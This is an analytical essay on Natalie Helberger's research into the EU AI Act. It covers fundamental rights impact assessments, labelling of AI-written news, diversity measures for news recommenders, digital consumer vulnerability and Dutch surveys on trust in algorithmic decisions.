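Article 27 of the Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights before they start. The European Parliament introduced this fundamental rights impact assessment after critics complained that the Commission's proposal contained nothing like it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to bodies governed by public law, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for certain financial purposes, such as credit scoring.

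Helberger concluded in her 2024 opinion that a political party would have to make the assessment if it counts as a body governed by public law. The assessment would describe which voters the system affects, how it might harm their privacy, freedom of expression or political participation, and how the party would address those harms. She wrote that a media company would not have to make one, because it is not such a body.

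Her summary leaves out private organisations that provide public services. A public broadcaster might belong to this group, or might be a body governed by public law, so her conclusion is more likely to hold for commercial newspapers than for the media as a whole. The position of political parties is also uncertain, because many European parties are private associations and it is not obvious that campaigning is a public service.

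The question arises for a news company only if it uses a high-risk system. One likely example is an online voting guide that recommends a party based on readers' views. The draft guidelines class AI systems of this kind as high-risk, whoever runs them. A commercial newspaper's voting guide and a party's persuasive chatbot would then both be high-risk, but it is possible that neither organisation would have to assess the effect on voters' rights. The providers of both systems would still have to manage risks, but they know less about the local election than the newspaper or the party does.

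An organisation required to make the assessment must send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire that the AI Office has to develop. According to *Article 27*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, the assessment complements any existing data protection impact assessment that partly overlaps with it.

Helberger's main objection is that the Act prescribes these procedures without specifying when a right is at risk or how to judge whether a precaution is sufficient. She calls this a "substantive vacuum". For example, a campaign chatbot might tell supporters of a rival party, truthfully, that there are long queues at their polling stations. The system is high-risk because the campaign intends it to affect turnout. The campaign can fill in the questionnaire by naming the affected voters, the right to political participation and the staff who supervise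 the chatbot. But the Act doesn't specify whether the campaign may send the message.

In practice, companies will often answer such questions first. The Act relies heavily on self-assessment, so technology companies, many of them from outside Europe, have to interpret fundamental rights and balance them against each other. Courts and specialised public bodies usually do this work. Under the Act, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a seat on an advisory forum, and national authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand documents and request tests. Helberger argues that these powers, too, are procedural. She also finds it curious that the Act gives no role to the European Court of Human Rights or the Council of Europe, which have spent decades working out what these rights require.

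Some of this vacuum is unavoidable. Whether a message interferes with the right to vote depends on its content, timing and audience, and no legislature could list every combination in advance. Laws on fundamental rights usually leave such questions to the courts, and Helberger acknowledges that the Council of Europe's convention on AI is just as abstract. Under the Act, however, the party first judges its own queue messages, and a court may not rule on them until two years after the election. Until then, the party's judgement stands unless an authority intervenes, and the Act gives the authority no clearer test than it gives the party.

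### Standards and templates in late 2026

Gornet and Maxwell agree that technical standards can't certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to establish them. But a standard can describe good practice, such as how to test whether a voting guide makes more mistakes for some groups of voters than for others. Such a test could give a judge evidence and save a small provider from having to invent a method, though it couldn't determine whether the guide discriminates in the legal sense. The Commission's request to the standards bodies covers ten topics drawn from the high-risk requirements, none of which is fundamental rights as such.

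Templates have similar advantages. A common questionnaire makes assessments cheaper and lets an authority compare campaigns' answers. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out key elements for a model template. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights and aimed mainly at public authorities, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. It warns against treating the assessment as a checklist, because the results should influence the decision to use a system, not justify it afterwards. Helberger similarly fears that attempts to make compliance simple for companies will reduce fundamental rights to a bureaucratic exercise.

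The standards are late. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, notes that the high-risk duties now have a fixed starting date. They will therefore begin even if the standards are incomplete. The Commission can issue its own "common specifications" where standards don't sufficiently protect fundamental rights. Without standards or common specifications, each provider will have to show in its own way that its system complies. A large technology company can pay specialists to do this, but a small political party that has become a provider by repurposing a chatbot probably can't.

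## What readers and consumers need: her research on the people affected

The AI Act imposes duties on publishers and campaigns, but it treats the readers and voters they address mostly as people to inform. Helberger and her colleagues have asked some of these readers and voters what they want to know and what they would do with the information.

### Labels on AI-written news

Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or manipulated with AI. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most newspapers have a responsible editor, so the exemption could cover nearly everything they print.

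The European Commission (2026) reads "public interest" broadly in its final guidelines, which it published two weeks before the rule began to apply on 2 August 2026. The rule covers an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, as well as a lifestyle article that compares diets for a disease. It does not cover a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, so people who get their news from such summaries are outside the rule.

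The guidelines are stricter about what counts as review. The newspaper can publish the council summary without a label if an editor checks the facts and has the authority to change or reject the text. It must label the summary if she only corrects the spelling, or if an AI system makes substantive changes after she has approved it.

A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without telling its readers, as Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. The machine-readable marks that providers must add do little to help those readers. Anthropic has watermarked the output of its model Claude since August, but the mark also appears on text that Claude has only proofread, and the company had not released a detector when Stan wrote.

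*AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024), which Helberger co-wrote, examined whether this rule gives readers what they want. The researchers showed each of 227 Dutch adults, drawn from a larger representative survey, one of two invented headlines, about either a private donation to the national museum or rising immigration. A label attributed the article to either a human journalist or artificial intelligence. Participants then rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

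Of all participants, 60.3% agreed that they would feel manipulated if they read AI-written news without being told, while 21.5% disagreed. But participants who saw a label naming AI as the author were about as willing to share the article, pay for it or report it as those who saw a label naming a human. The AI label reduced trust only in the immigration headline.

Piasecki and colleagues also asked what readers would like to be able to do. The most popular options were filtering out news from the source they had seen, reporting an article and complaining to the news organisation. Average agreement with filtering and reporting was only about 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint of 4. Piasecki and colleagues call this "moderately high" because they treat 3 as the midpoint. Some readers want these options, since 38.1% wanted to be able to complain, but the survey does not show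 that most do.

Helberger and her colleagues conclude that the exemption for edited text runs against readers' interests. The survey supports this only in part. The statement about manipulation did not mention an editor, so we don't know how many participants would still have felt manipulated if a journalist had checked every sentence. The statement was also leading because it supplied the word "manipulated". A neutral question comparing edited and unedited AI text would test the exemption better.

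Their legal argument does not depend on that figure. They ask what the label is for. If it is meant to help readers judge quality, the word "AI" is too little information, because both people and machines can write misleading articles. Nor can the label help readers exercise their rights if the Act gives them hardly any against such an article. The remaining justification is that people have a moral right to know when a text comes from a machine, but then it is hard to see why that right should disappear once an editor has read the text.

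The exemption may be about accountability. A reader who finds a mistake can hold the publisher responsible, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. Piasecki and colleagues wanted to exempt only text that a journalist has substantially transformed. The Commission did not adopt this reading, so an AI-written article still qualifies if an editor checks it thoroughly and finds nothing to change.

### How much a label should tell

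*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long labels about AI use in a study of 40 people recruited around a research institute. Everyone first read four articles without disclosure. In two further sessions, one group saw a single line about AI use, while the other saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and after each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

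| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which they would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed text lowered trust scores only for lifestyle articles. The fall in subscriptions was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant for articles that AI had largely written. In interviews, participants more often attributed checking a source to interest in the topic than to distrust.

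Even so, 22 of the 34 participants in the final analysis preferred the detailed version. Of the 11 who preferred the one-line version, 8 suggested a short label that readers could open for more information. This seems a sensible compromise, although Prajod and colleagues did not test it.

The experiment was small, and nearly two-thirds of the participants were between 25 and 34. Prajod and colleagues also excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure in at least one session, even though the instructions told them to read it. People reading the news in daily life get no such instructions, so labels may affect them less.

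*Transparency is More Than a Label* (Cools, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), which Helberger co-authored, reports similar wishes from three focus groups with 21 Dutch citizens in the summer of 2024. Participants wanted the label at the top of the article, near the author's name, and in a colour that stood out. Some thought an article written by AI needed a label but one proofread by AI did not. One proposed separate labels for full, partial and slight use of AI. Participants also expected more explanation for political news than for an article about volleyball.

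Participants doubted that labels would always help. One asked whether anyone would notice another small icon beside the social media buttons. Another said that if a source they trusted published AI-generated material, "my trust would be completely gone". This reaction may partly reflect the examples participants had just seen, which were AI-generated items from websites flagged for such content, including a story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought a yacht with American aid money. They might have been more relaxed about an AI summary in their usual newspaper.

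There is still little evidence on how newsrooms apply the rule. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) describes a study that begins in Hungary, Romania and Germany, with a first report planned for November 2026. Its researchers record what news organisations publish about their use of AI and ask editors what happens before publication. They can't tell from outside whether a newsroom complies, because an article without a label may be the work of a person, or an editor may have reviewed it properly.

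This makes the exemption hard to supervise, and the quality of the review may be changing. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure. A newsroom that produces more text with the same number of editors will be tempted to count a quick glance as a review.

### What a news recommender is for

Readers can only notice a label on an article they see, and many news sites use software to choose which articles to show. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Helberger compares four ideas of democracy and argues that we can't judge whether such software serves democracy until we decide which idea we mean.

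Suppose a town plans to close its swimming pool, and one reader of the local newspaper clicks mostly on football. Under the liberal model, she decides what matters to her. A good recommender finds what interests her and respects her privacy, even if that means showing her football every day. Under the participatory model, citizens should take part in public life, so the recommender should make sure that she hears about the pool in a form she finds accessible, and should reflect the range of opinion in the town.

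Under the deliberative model, readers should meet opposing arguments on equal terms and in a calm tone, and they need enough articles in common to discuss the plan. Under the critical model, the recommender looks for people left out of this polite debate, such as disabled residents who have no other place to exercise. It may show angry or provocative articles, because a calm tone can favour those who already have influence.

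*Recommenders with a Mission* (2021), which Helberger wrote with the computer scientist Sanne Vrijenhoek and four others, turns these ideals into five measures. Calibration measures how well recommendations match a reader's interests, and fragmentation measures how much different readers' lists differ. Activation measures the emotional force of the articles, representation compares the viewpoints in them, and alternative voices measures how often people from minority groups appear.

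Representation shows how much depends on the model. Imagine that 75% of the opinions in the newspaper's coverage favour closing the pool and 25% oppose it. A participatory recommender would aim for the same proportions, a deliberative one for 50% each, and a critical one for the reverse, 25% in favour and 75% against. The distance between a list and its target can be expressed as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

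D = Σ t × log₂(t / r)

Here t is a viewpoint's share in the target and r is its share in the recommended list. The distance is 0 when the list matches the target exactly. If a list contains four opinions in favour and four against, its distance from the participatory target is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), which is 0.44 − 0.25, or 0.19.

| Opinions in the list | Participatory target | Deliberative target | Critical target |
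|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in favour, 2 against | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 4 in favour, 4 against | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 in favour, 6 against | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 |

No list scores best on every measure, so an editor who asks an engineer for "more diversity" has to choose a specific target and defend it. The liberal model has no target for viewpoints.

The arithmetic is easy, but software first has to recognise that an article opposes the closure, which is difficult if the author is ironic or quotes both sides. The formula also fails if a list omits a viewpoint, because the distance becomes infinite. In a follow-up, *RADio* (2022), Vrijenhoek and other colleagues used a related measure that stays within fixed limits. A balanced list does not guarantee balanced reading, since our football fan may scroll past every article about the pool.

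European law comes closest to the liberal model. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling. This rule gives readers a choice but doesn't require the alternative to include more viewpoints.

### Digital vulnerability

A shop can use similar technology to decide what to offer a customer, when and in what words. EU consumer law usually judges such practices by their effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 gives special protection to groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but expects other consumers to look after themselves.

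Helberger, Marijn Sax, Joanna Strycharz and Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz challenge this division in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). They argue that digital markets can make any consumer vulnerable. A seller controls and can keep adjusting the environment in which people choose, and collects data on how they behave there. Consumers see only their own version and can't tell what the seller has learned about them.

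Suppose a careful, well-educated man has just lost his job and can't sleep. Even without data on any of this, a shopping app may detect from his past behaviour that he buys more after midnight when a countdown clock is running, and so show him one. By the law's usual description he is an average consumer, but Helberger and colleagues would call him vulnerable, because the app can detect and exploit a weakness that he may not know he has. On this view, a legal assessment should examine the seller's power and the app's design before any shortcomings of the customer.

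One objection is that if everyone is vulnerable, the term no longer distinguishes people who need extra help. A child or a person with a gambling addiction is at greater risk from the countdown clock than a tired lawyer is, and an authority with few inspectors has to decide whose complaints to handle first. A rule that treats all adults as defenceless might also restrict personalisation that many of them like.

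Helberger and colleagues can partly answer this by distinguishing a general susceptibility, which everybody has, from the actual vulnerability it becomes in some circumstances. People differ in how often they become vulnerable and how badly it harms them, so the law can still protect particular groups. But an authority could not rank those groups using the concept alone. It works better as a reason to regulate design. In an earlier report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Helberger, Micklitz and others proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that its data-driven practices are fair. The sleepless man would then not have to prove how the app influenced him, which he could hardly do.

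The courts have moved a little in this direction. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice kept the average consumer as the standard but accepted that cognitive biases may impair that consumer's decisions. The AI Act bans some systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but this is still a list of particular weaknesses. Its duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine again refers to someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Piasecki and colleagues recommend that publishers instead write their AI disclosures assuming that a child or a vulnerable adult may read them.

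The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation, could go further. The European Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the Council must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so for now consumers must rely mainly on the 2005 directive.

### When a machine decides

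Two articles from 2020 use a survey, conducted well before ChatGPT, that asked 958 Dutch adults about decisions made by AI. For *In AI we trust?*, Theo Araujo, Helberger, Sanne Kruikemeier and de Vreese gave participants scenarios from the media, health care and the courts in which either an AI system or a human expert made a decision. When asked about society in general, participants worried about the risks of automated decisions and had mixed views on their fairness and usefulness. But when they judged a specific decision, they often rated AI as highly as the expert, or higher.

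In *Who is the fairest of them all?*, Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese found that most participants thought an AI system would decide more fairly than a person. Many explained that a machine has no emotions and relies on data. Others preferred a human because machines lack emotion, or pointed out that a programmer's views may enter the system. Answers varied with age and education.

These figures describe what people expected of a technology that few of them had knowingly dealt with, not whether its decisions were fair. A system without emotions can still discriminate. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

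More recent surveys suggest greater caution, though their questions were different. In the 2024 news experiment, Dutch participants trusted the headline on immigration less when it was attributed to AI. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. In the countries they had also surveyed before ChatGPT, trust had fallen while use had grown. Neither result shows whether the Dutch would still choose the machine as the fairer judge. Finding out would require asking them the 2020 question again, preferably with a scenario that includes a way to appeal.
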